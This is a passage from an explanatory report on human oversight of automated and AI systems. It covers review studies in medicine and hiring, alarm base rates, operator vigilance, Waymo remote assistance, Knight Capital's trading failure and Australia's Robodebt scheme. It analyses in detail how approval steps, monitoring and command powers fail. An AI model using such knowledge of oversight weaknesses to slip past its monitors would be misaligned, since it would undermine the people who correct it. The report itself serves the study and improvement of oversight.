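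In the first block, the physicians added errors, raising the error rate from the 10% the AI would have had alone to about 19%. According to the formula, they must have rejected roughly 10% to 21% of the AI's correct answers, depending on how many of its errors they caught. In the last block, the AI gave no correct answers to reject, so the physicians' accuracy of 58% equals *c*.

In the three later blocks, the physicians did better than the AI but worse than they would have done without it, judging by the group that answered before seeing the AI's advice. That group's initial answers were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, but after seeing the advice they changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse. Their confidence in those initial answers also fell, and did so sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised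 accuracy led participants to doubt themselves rather than the AI. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and the number rose to 18 when they were asked directly about changes in the system.

In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further clue that something was wrong, so they cannot fully separate the effects of this mismatch from those of the bad advice. However, the unaided answers came from the same mismatched material and showed no significant decline, so the mismatch alone probably does not explain the result. How far the findings apply to a hospital is harder to judge. A physician there can examine the patient and order other tests, but may also be tired, short of time and used to an AI that has worked well for months.

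In the experiment, deciding before seeing the system's answer did not stop people from giving up a correct view when the system confidently gave a different answer. This is a serious problem for the common advice to have reviewers decide first. Deciding first still records the reviewer's independent judgment, and Schlicker and colleagues note that it may help preserve diagnostic skill.

### Professionals with a biased adviser

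Reviewers can fail in ways other than accepting too much advice. In a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany would prevent an AI from discriminating (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as applicants. They tested how well the applicants would do in a job by having them add up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. They tested how the applicants would treat a lender by giving them a loan that tripled in value and letting them decide how much to repay. The researchers then trained models to predict the results. The "generic" models used each applicant's gender and nationality as well as age, education, income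 and interview score, and they strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

Each professional then chose between applicants in 12 pairs, either alone or with grades from one of the models. Those with a model saw how much weight it gave to each characteristic. The researchers also told them whether relying on the model might lead them to discriminate. No applicant got the job or the loan until a professional chose, so the professionals were in the loop for every decision.

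They followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Without AI, their choices favoured women and Germans. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians. With the fair AI, the gender bias disappeared but the nationality bias remained.

Even so, when an AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned significantly more money by following the AI every time, since their pay depended on how the chosen applicant had performed. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore see their main finding as *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to follow a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. In terms of the formula, the professionals overturned many recommendations without concentrating on the ones that most needed it, so a high override rate does not prove that review is working.

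Two features of the design probably made the task harder. The professionals saw the same facts about each applicant as the generic model used, so they had no independent evidence with which to correct it. In follow-up interviews, participants said that their value lay in judging an applicant's particular situation and "soft" qualities, which they could hardly do in the experiment. The payments also rewarded performance but not fairness. Real employers may create a similar conflict, since the interviewees put their company's interests ahead of their own view of what was fair. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

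EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's summary, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. The experiment supports this for people who choose between applicants one pair at a time. This kind of discrimination is a pattern across many decisions, so any single choice of a man over a woman may look reasonable. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore recommend regularly monitoring outcomes and reviewing overrides.

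### When the two together beat either alone

Schlicker and colleagues propose two possible standards for successful oversight. The first requires the person and the AI together to do better than the AI alone, and the second requires them to do no worse than the person alone. The physicians in the heart-sound study failed the first standard while the AI was reliable and the second once it became unreliable. Doing better than either alone would clearly justify using both, but this is difficult when one is much better than the other.

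A trial by Goh and colleagues illustrates the difficulty. It was the only randomised trial Sánchez found that compared physicians' open-ended diagnosis with and without a language model. Fifty physicians worked through written cases, some with only ordinary reference materials and some with GPT-4 as well. The median score was 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, well above both groups. The trial used only six cases and a model that is now old, but a newer and stronger model would leave physicians even fewer errors to correct.

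The trial did not test why the physicians gained so little. They may have asked GPT-4 poor questions, held on to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions. Sánchez offers another hypothesis, that a diagnosis an AI proposes in fluent prose takes more effort to check than a spot it marks on an image. The physician can look at the spot, but has to redo much of the diagnostic reasoning to find out whether the diagnosis is right.

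Colonoscopy fits this explanation. The software marks a possible growth during the procedure, and the endoscopist looks more closely. In a randomised trial with 685 patients, using the software raised the share of colonoscopies in which endoscopists found at least one adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. Nobody has directly tested whether ease of checking explains why such results differ from those of the GPT-4 trial, and the tasks differ in many other ways. Designers can still usefully ask whether a reviewer can check an output with much less work than it would take to produce it.

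Training reviewers about AI does not remove the problem. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Some received suggestions from a language model with serious errors planted in three of six cases. They reasoned less accurately than those who received suggestions without the planted errors. The trial included no untrained physicians, so it cannot show whether they would have done even worse.

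### Reading mammograms

Breast screening has the best evidence that people and AI can work well together in a real service. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, and disagreements are settled by discussion or by another reader. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis, identifies three ways to add AI to this process. The AI can act as an independent second reader, sort the examinations by risk, or show its marks to the radiologists as they read.

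The Swedish MASAI trial combined the last two. The AI's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read an examination, and the AI marked suspicious findings for them (Lund University). Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this arrangement or to ordinary double reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results.

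| Result | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screening rounds, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The radiologists found more cancers without recalling more healthy women. An earlier analysis, which Sánchez summarises, found that their reading workload fell by 44%. The difference in cancers diagnosed between rounds could be due to chance, so the trial shows the new arrangement was no worse on that measure, but not that it was better. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

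This meets the second of Schlicker and colleagues' standards, since people with AI did at least as well as people without it. The trial shows that AI can help radiologists, but it cannot address the first standard, whether radiologists improve on the AI, because no group of women had their mammograms read by AI alone. It also did not test what would happen if the software began to fail, the situation in which the heart-sound physicians did badly.

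In the MASAI trial, a radiologist is in the loop for the decision to recall a woman, but the AI sets by default how many radiologists look at her images. If the AI wrongly assigned a woman with cancer to a single reading, no second radiologist would check her images.

Other arrangements keep the human and machine judgements further apart. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, in which radiologists read the mammograms without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score exceeded a set limit, the examination went to a consensus discussion even if neither radiologist had selected it. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that reading by one radiologist plus AI led to 4% more cancers found at screening and 4% fewer recalls than reading by two radiologists. Unlike in cognitive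 forcing, a radiologist who disagrees with the AI does not have to decide alone whether to back down, because the disagreement goes to a discussion.

That discussion can still go wrong. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* examined past mammograms from 50,000 women at two NHS centres, with AI in place of the second reader. In a reader study, 22 people arbitrated the 8,732 cases that needed it. The result was no worse than with two human readers, within a margin of five percentage points, and took less work. The arbitrators overruled many of the AI's mistaken recalls (*c*), but they also overruled its recalls of some women whose cancers appeared before or at the next screening round (*o*). It took a long follow-up to reveal those missed chances, because a correct recall that an arbitrator cancels looks like a false alarm on the day.

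Results vary with the software and how a programme uses it, so the Swedish findings may not apply everywhere. The NHS has begun recruiting for its own trial, EDITH, which will invite nearly 700,000 women, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

### Which decisions suit an approval step

An approval step suits infrequent, consequential decisions that can wait and that a person can judge on evidence the system did not supply. A large transfer from a company's account to a new supplier is a good example. The bank handles few of these, the company can usually wait an hour, and a mistake may be ruinous. An analyst can also check the transfer independently of the fraud score by phoning the company on a number already on file and asking whether it meant to pay. An approval step is poorly suited to card payments at a supermarket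 till, because the customer cannot wait and the analyst seldom has much information that the software lacks.

Of these conditions, independent evidence seems to matter most. Radiologists who screen for breast cancer have many mammograms to read and limited time for each. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* notes that those in programmes such as Germany's interpret hundreds of images a week, most of them without signs of cancer. But each radiologist has the image and the training to read it, and the programme later learns about many of the cancers it missed. An organisation can therefore manage a large number of cases if it provides enough skilled people to examine them. Keeping decisions few and slow is mostly a way to make sure that each case gets that attention.

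Besides independent evidence, a reviewer needs enough skill at the task and enough confidence to trust that evidence over the machine. The heart-sound participants could replay every recording as often as they liked, and Dratsch's radiologists had the mammograms in front of them, but both groups still followed wrong advice.

Even when all these conditions hold, an approval step cannot catch every kind of error. A reviewer who sees one case at a time will struggle to notice discrimination or a gradual malfunction, since both show up mainly across many cases. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers, with tools for tracking results on a large scale, may be better able to detect such problems than a physician treating patients under time pressure.

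A very accurate system may also leave reviewers too little to correct. Sánchez cites an AI that screened 900 people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist checking each result. It found 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without the disease, meeting the targets its developers had agreed in advance for approval in the United States. Requiring a specialist's approval might still be worthwhile, but that would need evidence that specialists correct more errors than they introduce.

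An organisation can test this on its own staff. The bank could have analysts review past payments whose outcome it now knows, under normal time pressure, then count how many errors they catch and how many correct outputs they overturn. The mix of cases should resemble the real one, because people may be more alert when one case in three contains an error than when one in a hundred does. This makes the test slow for an accurate system. If the software is wrong 1% of the time, the analysts would have to review 5,000 payments to see about 50 errors.

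## Human-on-the-loop: how monitoring and stepping in works and fails

The system keeps running while the person on the loop works out whether anything is wrong, so they have to step in before it does harm. Because the system doesn't wait for approval, a few people can oversee far more decisions than they could approve one by one. But even an overseer with full authority to stop the system may fail to prevent harm if they act a minute too late.

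### From the signal to a safe state

Suppose a faulty update makes the bank's software block every payment to one supermarket chain. Stopping it takes six steps:

1. *Signal:* the monitoring screen shows a jump in blocked payments.
2. *Noticing:* an analyst sees the jump.
3. *Understanding:* the analyst works out that the software is at fault and that fraudsters are not attacking the chain.
4. *Deciding:* the analyst chooses between cancelling the blocks one at a time and switching the software off.
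5. *Acting:* the analyst uses the control, or finds a manager who is allowed to.
6. *Reaching a safe state:* the blocks stop and shoppers can pay again.

If *t* is the time each step takes, and the clock starts when the fault does, the intervention succeeds only if

*t*(signal) + *t*(noticing) + *t*(understanding) + *t*(deciding) + *t*(acting) + *t*(safe state) < *t*(harm)

where *t*(harm) is the time from the start of the fault to the harm that people want to prevent. If the screen shows only a daily total, the first step may last until midnight, and nothing the analyst does after that will help the morning's shoppers.

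A car leaves much less time. At 110 km/h it covers 30.6 metres a second. If it warns its driver that it cannot handle the road ahead, and the driver needs five seconds to look up, take in the scene and take control, the car travels about 150 metres in that time. The five seconds are an assumption, and drivers vary. Firm braking, at 7 metres per second squared, takes about another 67 metres, so an obstacle has to be about 220 metres away when the warning sounds for the car to stop in time. At 50 km/h, the same driver could stop within about 83 metres.

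Designers can provide an earlier warning, lower the speed or let the machine reach a safe state on its own. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that the right remedy depends on the time available. Writing mainly about industrial plants, she thought operators could shut down a process by hand if it could safely run for several minutes while they worked out what was happening. For somewhat faster failures, operators can gain time with a response they have practised often on a simulator. A failure that unfolds within a few seconds needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge argued, they should not build the process. Missile defence raises the same problem because people may have only seconds to decide.

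People can easily underestimate how long it takes to understand a situation before taking control. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over suddenly has not had that time to prepare. A driver may have both hands on the wheel within five seconds and still not know that there is a motorcycle in the next lane.

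### Why most alarms are false

Nobody can watch every decision, so human overseers usually rely on an alarm to know when to step in. When faults are rare, most alarms are false even if the alarm system is very accurate.

Suppose that one case in 1,000 is a real fault, and that the alarm catches 99% of faults but also sounds in 1% of normal cases. Among 100,000 cases there are 100 faults, which set off 99 alarms. The other 99,900 cases are normal, but 1% of them, or 999, set off an alarm too. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms are real, which is about 1 in 11. In general,

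share of alarms that are real = *rs* / (*rs* + (1 − *r*)*f*)

where *r* is the share of cases that are faults, *s* is the share of faults that the alarm catches, and *f* is the share of normal cases in which it sounds. The table keeps the same alarm and changes only how often faults occur.

| Faults | Real alarms per 100,000 cases | False alarms per 100,000 cases | Share of alarms that are real |
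|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 990 | 990 | 1 in 2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99 | 999 | About 1 in 11 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 1,000 | About 1 in 100 |

As the system becomes more reliable, its overseer has less reason to believe any particular alarm. An analyst who has seen ten false alarms for every real one will sensibly expect the next to be false, and will probably respond more slowly or look less carefully. Clinicians using the sepsis model that Sánchez described were in roughly this position.

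If one case in 1,000 is a fault, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.1% for half the alarms to be real. Raising the alarm's threshold would lower the rate but usually make the alarm miss more faults. A second alarm helps if it uses different evidence. If the bank alerted an analyst only when two independent alarms of this quality both sounded, it would miss about 2% of faults instead of 1%, but about nine in ten alerts would be real. Two alarms that use the same data tend to be wrong together, so the bank might pair an alarm for a jump in blocks with one for a jump in calls from annoyed customers. However, the calls come later, so waiting for them leaves less time to step in.

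### Watching a system that seldom fails

An operator without an alarm has to rely on attention, which does not last. Bainbridge, citing vigilance studies, particularly Mackworth's from 1950, wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. She concluded that people cannot watch for unlikely faults and that an audible alarm has to do it. But then somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks, and operators do not check equipment well once it has worked for a long time. The safety driver of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 had to keep this kind of watch.

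Some common ways of keeping operators alert do not work. Operators who have to log readings can copy the numbers without taking them in. Making the computer fail more often would give operators more to notice, but they would stop trusting it. Even active checking can make operators perform worse. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which this happened with a computer's help, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

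The "ironies" of the title are ways in which automation produces the opposite of what its designers expected. Designers automate what they know how to and leave the operator with the rest, which usually includes rescuing the system when it fails. This is harder than running it normally, and operators lose the skill because they no longer practise. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one makes it swing above and below the target. Someone who has only watched for months may have become inexperienced again. If the process then swings, they may be unable to tell whether the plant is faulty or they are handling it badly.

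Operators also have to judge a computer that their employer installed because it does the job better than they do. If it processes more factors than a person can, and faster, no one can check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and may not know enough to do so. Bainbridge called this an "impossible task". In 1983, many operators had at least learned to run their plants by hand, but she reported a concern that automated systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations would not have.

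Bainbridge's remedies take time and money. Operators could run the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, where that isn't possible, practise on a simulator. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so operators need to learn general strategies as well as specific responses. More reliable automation gives operators less practice on the job, so the most reliable systems may need the most training. Designers can also make faults easier to see. An automatic control may hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, so Bainbridge wanted such controls to monitor unusual movements and to "fail obviously".

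*Ironies of Automation* draws on earlier research and industrial experience, not a new experiment, so half an hour is not an exact limit for every job. Its argument about lost practice does not depend on that figure, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* applies that argument to people who supervise AI agents. It describes experienced developers who trusted a coding agent's plan to match what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save time, but the developer will miss any fault that shows up in neither the plan nor the tests.

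### How many machines one person can supervise

Giving one person several machines to supervise keeps them busier but leaves less attention for each machine. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, estimate how many robots one person can operate effectively, a number they call *fan-out*. It depends on the robot's *neglect time* (NT), which is how long it can work without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. It also depends on *interaction effort* (IE), which is roughly how long the person needs to get the robot going again. The formula is

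fan-out = (IE + NT) / IE

If each robot needs one minute of attention and then works alone for nine, one person can run ten robots by attending to each in turn.

In practice, fan-out is usually lower. Someone with ten robots has to remember what each was doing, so each interaction takes longer. If it takes two minutes instead of one, fan-out falls from 10 to 5.5. Robots can also get in each other's way, so that adding another achieves nothing. More autonomy does not always help, because a robot that works alone for longer may need such elaborate instructions that its operator saves no time. Most of the operator's effort is mental and hard to time directly, so Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, measured fan-out and how long robots stay active, then calculated the effort from those.

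The formula's main weakness for oversight is that it uses averages. One person can run ten robots if they need attention at different times, but if all ten need it at once, the last robot waits nine minutes.

The default determines what happens while a decision waits for review. Suppose an analyst at the bank needs 20 seconds to judge each notice of a block and has a one-minute veto window. If six notices arrive together, the analyst can judge three, and the other three blocks go ahead unseen. With an approval step, all six payments would wait, and the last customer would stand at the till for two minutes. People notice when an overloaded approval queue slows down, but when a veto window is overloaded, decisions go through unchecked and the screen may look normal.

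### Remote assistance for driverless taxis

Companies that run driverless vehicles have to decide how many remote assistants to employ. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies about these assistants, who advise vehicles from a distance. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its assistants can give information or advice but cannot drive the trucks. If nobody responds to a truck's request, it performs a safe manoeuvre on its own, such as pulling off the freeway.

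Waymo's reply, which the senator published with Aurora's, describes a similar arrangement for taxis. The assistants answer requests from any car that sends one, but they do not watch the cars. The exchange usually lasts seconds. The car's software stays in control while it waits, resolves most requests itself before an answer arrives, and can reject the answer.

By the causal test, a Waymo assistant is on the loop when the car can proceed without an answer, and in the loop when the car stays put until it gets one. Either way, the car's software has to detect that it needs help. If it makes a mistake with high confidence, it sends no request and no assistant can step in. Other companies give assistants different powers. May Mobility's can approve moves outside a vehicle's usual limits, which is closer to an approval step. Tesla's can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour, according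 to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on the companies' answers.

Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for more than 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per assistant. Whether that is enough depends on how often the vehicles send requests, which all seven companies refused to disclose. If each request took 20 seconds to handle, an assistant would be constantly busy if each of the 43 vehicles sent one about every 14 minutes. The real load may be much lighter, because not every vehicle is on the road at once and Waymo says requests per mile have fallen.

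Requests for human help can surge above their average rate, as they did in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally request confirmation. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday, and their requests created a backlog. Some responses came so late that the waiting cars added to the congestion. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that this appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

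Some robotaxis also blocked others. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance treats each car separately. When many cars stop at busy junctions during a power cut, the people stuck behind them are worse off and perhaps less safe, even though stopping is a safe state for a single car that cannot determine how to proceed on a quiet street.

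Markey's office was particularly concerned about transmission delays, which averaged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds one way, depending on the company. No federal standard limits them. Research cited in the report suggests that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make it dangerous to drive a car remotely. When people only advise the car, their thinking time matters more than the transmission delay. At 110 km/h, a car covers less than 8 metres in 250 milliseconds, the median delay for Waymo's assistants in the Philippines, but about 30 metres for every second an assistant spends thinking. Remote assistance is therefore too slow to prevent an imminent collision, and Waymo says it is not meant for that purpose.

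A quick answer can also be wrong. On 12 January 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. There was no crash, according to a preliminary account by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents (*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*, 2026).

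The car had been right to stop, but the assistant's answer led it to pass the school bus illegally. All seven companies had assured the senator that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, and his office thinks this incident casts doubt on that assurance. The NTSB had not yet determined why the assistant answered "No". Removing the assistants would not have solved the problem, since a month earlier Waymo had recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software after other incidents in which its cars passed stopped school buses.

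### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, senior staff at the American brokerage Knight Capital saw signs of trouble as soon as the market opened, but the firm still lost more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes what happened. Knight consented to the order without admitting or denying its findings. The software at fault was an ordinary automated trading system, but the people watching it had the same task as anyone on the loop of an AI system.

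Knight had been installing new code on eight servers that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. A technician missed one server, which still held an old program called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003, and in 2005 had moved the function that detected when an order was complete, without retesting Power Peg. The new code reused a setting that had once activated the old program. When orders with that setting reached the eighth server, Power Peg started and kept sending orders to the market after the customers' orders had been filled. In about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second.

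From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails about an error described as "Power Peg disabled". The market did not open until 9:30, so someone who understood the emails would have had nearly an hour and a half to find the fault. But Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

When the market opened, senior staff noticed a large position growing in an account with a limit of $2 million. The monitoring tool raised no alarm and did not show the limit, so staff had to know it already. Heavy trading also delayed the tool's reports and made them inaccurate. Because the account held positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where they had come from.

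The technology team then searched for the fault while the orders kept going out. In one attempt to fix it, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which caused further orders to activate Power Peg on those servers too.

Knight could have stopped the losses without understanding Power Peg, by disconnecting the system from the market and looking for the fault afterwards. That would have interrupted genuine customers' orders, but the eventual loss averaged about $10 million for each of the 45 minutes. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide staff in such an incident and needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. A rule to disconnect whenever nobody can explain a large breach of a limit lets staff reach a safe state before they work out most of what went wrong.

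Automatic controls could have acted even sooner. Knight had no adequate control to compare the orders leaving the system with those entering it, and no firm-wide limit that would automatically stop new orders. It did have automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one trading group. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first enforcement action under a 2010 rule on access to markets, according to the SEC (2013).

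### Reviewing the logs afterwards

Delayed review removes the time pressure, but only because each mistake has already happened. Faas and colleagues followed university tutors doing this kind of review for three months. The tutors found the workload manageable and had plenty of freedom in how they did it, but by the end all eight found it repetitive, and one described it as "like a chore". Faas and colleagues suggest that live monitoring can fail to hold people's attention because little happens, and that delayed review can do so because it is repetitive.

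The tutors were also unsure what counted as a mistake. One realised they had judged something a problem in one conversation and taken the opposite view in another. Practice did not help much at first. Between the fifth and ninth weeks, only one tutor's questionnaire showed a growing sense of mastery.

In the ninth week, the researchers added five features to the review screen and used the tutors' earlier feedback to revise the AI assistant's instructions. The tutors particularly liked a filter for choosing which conversations to review and a page for sharing interesting conversations with each other. Their sense of mastery then rose in seven of eight cases, but they still doubted whether their feedback mattered. Faas and colleagues conclude that better screens cannot remove these doubts or settle how the assistant should behave. Someone with authority has to set the standard and make sure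 corrections reach the system.

The tutors used the new screen for only about three weeks, and the study looked at their experience of the work, not how many errors they caught. Making the work more interesting could even make it less effective, because tutors who use a filter to pick unusual conversations may never see an error that the assistant repeats in hundreds of dull ones. Since they could read only a fraction of the 2,493 interactions, it would make sense to choose some at random.

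### Where this form fits

On-the-loop oversight works best when a system makes many decisions that are mostly reversible, its faults show up quickly, and people can easily return it to a safe state. Blocking card payments at the till meets these conditions fairly well. An analyst who misses the veto window can still lift the block and let the customer try again, which gives people more time to correct a mistake before it causes serious harm. A large transfer to a new account is harder to reverse, so it is better to require approval first.

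The person watching also has to be able to see the fault. A sudden jump in blocks at one supermarket chain is easy to see on a screen, but a slight tendency to block customers with foreign names is no easier to spot during live monitoring than when approving cases one at a time.

Stopping an AI system may not leave it in a safe state. A taxi can usually pull over, but an aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its pilots have to keep it stable while they deal with the fault. Switching off the bank's fraud software would end the wrongful blocks but also let real fraudsters through. The bank's analysts will hesitate to switch it off unless they have a fallback, such as an older set of rules or a temporary limit on payments.

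## Human-in-command: deciding whether, when and how a system is used

An analyst who wants to switch off the bank's fraud software needs permission and something to use in its place. The people in command decide both, usually long before anything goes wrong. They also have to decide whether the bank should use the software at all, even if it works as intended, because approval screens and alarms do not prompt anyone to consider that question.

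### Five powers

Human-in-command authority consists of five powers: to authorise a system's use, set its purpose and limits, see its overall effects, suspend it and withdraw it. Different people usually hold these powers, and an organisation can lose one without noticing because it still has the others.

At a bank, a risk committee may authorise new systems. In a government, a minister may decide, and armed forces may have senior officials review a weapon before anyone fields it. Whoever authorises a system needs to know how often it is wrong and for whom, what the alternatives are, and whether the law allows it. They also need to decide while they can still refuse. A committee that sees the proposal after the bank has signed the contract and laid off half its analysts can only agree to it. Sometimes the committee never sees a proposal, because a supplier has added an AI feature to software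 the bank already uses.

The manager responsible for the work, here the head of fraud, usually sets the purpose and limits within bounds that the committee has approved. The manager needs to know what the developers tested the system for and what staff use it for, which may differ. A score designed to detect stolen cards can end up being used to decide who may open an account. The limits may also exist only in a policy document. An exemption for salary payments, for example, has no effect if nobody has programmed it into the software.

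Seeing overall effects is the hardest of the five. Compliance or audit staff usually collect the evidence and executives receive it. Complaints are a poor guide, because people complain only if they know about a decision, suspect it is wrong and have the time and confidence to contest it. Suppose the software wrongly blocks 1,000 customers in a month, 200 of whom speak little of the bank's language. If 5% of the fluent speakers complain but only 1% of the other customers do, the bank receives 42 complaints, only two of them from the group that makes up a fifth of those wrongly blocked. Phoning a random sample of blocked customers, with an interpreter where necessary, would show the effects more accurately. Even good evidence does little good if managers tone it down at each level before passing it up, or if the monthly report shows only how much fraud the software prevented.

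The power to suspend the system often belongs to a duty manager rather than the board, because it may be needed at short notice. That manager needs to know what would justify a suspension and what will do the work in the meantime. Knight Capital's staff could have disconnected their trading system but had no guidance on when to do it. The power is also less useful when too few people can do the work manually. If the bank once had 40 analysts who could check payments by hand and now has six, switching off the software means letting nearly everything through or blocking nearly everything. If a supplier runs the software on its own computers, the bank may have to ask the supplier to stop it, even where the law obliges the bank itself to suspend use.

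Permanently withdrawing a system usually requires the same authority as adopting it. The people who decide need to know how much withdrawal will cost, which other systems rely on this one, and what the organisation owes to people it has already harmed. Withdrawal can be too expensive if the contract is long or the supplier holds the only usable copy of the data. Those with the power to withdraw a system may also be reluctant to do so, since they are often the people who approved it and would have to admit a mistake.

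### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme did great harm without a software fault. The government used the scheme, which began as a 2015 federal budget measure, to recover welfare payments it believed it had overpaid. The software used *income averaging*, which spread a person's yearly income from tax records evenly across the year, and compared the result with what the person had reported while receiving benefits. This was simple arithmetic, not machine learning, but the people in command of an AI system could make every mistake that followed.

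Suppose someone is out of work for the first half of a year, claims benefits and truthfully reports no income. They then find a job and earn A$26,000 in the second half. Averaging spreads this evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each, including the 13 in which they earned nothing. The person therefore appears to have hidden A$13,000 and to owe the government money.

The debt is false even though the division is correct. APRA (2024), Australia's financial regulator, summarises the official finding that the scheme gave inaccurate results and broke the Social Security Act's rules for calculating income. According to Mortgage Business, the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people while the scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people,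 or about A$2,000 each.

An approval step could easily have missed this. An official who checked each notice against the tax record would have found that the software had divided correctly. One who asked for payslips might have spotted the false debt, but by late 2016 the government was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ, a magazine for lawyers. At 15 minutes a case, checking them would have taken about 130 full-time staff. Monitoring would have done no better, because a monitor looks for departures from normal operation, and the software produced false debts when it was working normally.

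People who had no control over the scheme could also see the problem. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, who hear challenges to government decisions, repeatedly rejected income averaging when they reviewed individual debts. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that the scheme carried on regardless. A tribunal member could cancel the debt under review but had no power over the next 20,000 notices. Only the people in command could connect those rulings and stop the scheme for everyone, including those who had paid without complaint.

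The Prime Minister of Australia's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* lists victims, public servants, community organisations and legal experts among those who raised concerns that ministers dismissed or ignored. The statement comes from political opponents of the government that ran the scheme, but the inquiry also heard evidence that officials ignored advice about its legality. Public reports before Christmas 2016 described struggling families receiving debt notices and young people in despair. Mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving notices later gave evidence. The scheme continued for almost three more years, until the Federal Court ruled it unlawful in late 2019. In 2020 the government reduced the averaged debts to zero, settled a class action for A$1.2 billion, and apologised.

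The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry with legal powers to obtain evidence, examined why lawyers, the tribunal, the Ombudsman and the information commissioner "did not or could not" prevent the scheme from continuing. Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) describes an additional, sealed chapter of the commission's report that recommends referring individuals for civil and criminal prosecution.

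Much of the damage stems from the decision to authorise the scheme. In her preface, reproduced in Self-Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, Commissioner Catherine Holmes calls it remarkable how little interest there seems to have been in the scheme's legality and how rushed its introduction was. Several of the 57 recommendations from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme would make it harder to authorise a scheme in this way. Under these recommendations, every new policy proposal should state whether it needs a change in the law. Any legal advice on that point should accompany the proposal when it goes to other agencies and ministers, along with a statement of whether the government's own solicitor has reviewed and agrees with the advice.

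Another recommendation may matter as much, though it sounds trivial. A department should either have draft legal advice finalised within three months of receiving it or record why it decided not to. Otherwise, officials can leave unwelcome advice in draft, where nobody has to act on it.

Other recommendations aim to keep leaders informed. Frontline staff should be able to report problems openly, and managers should have to respond. Senior staff should spend time serving the public themselves. The social services department should have a system for alerting its most senior official to every significant tribunal decision. These measures address cases where staff across an organisation each know part of what is happening, but its leaders know too little, or can plausibly claim that they do.

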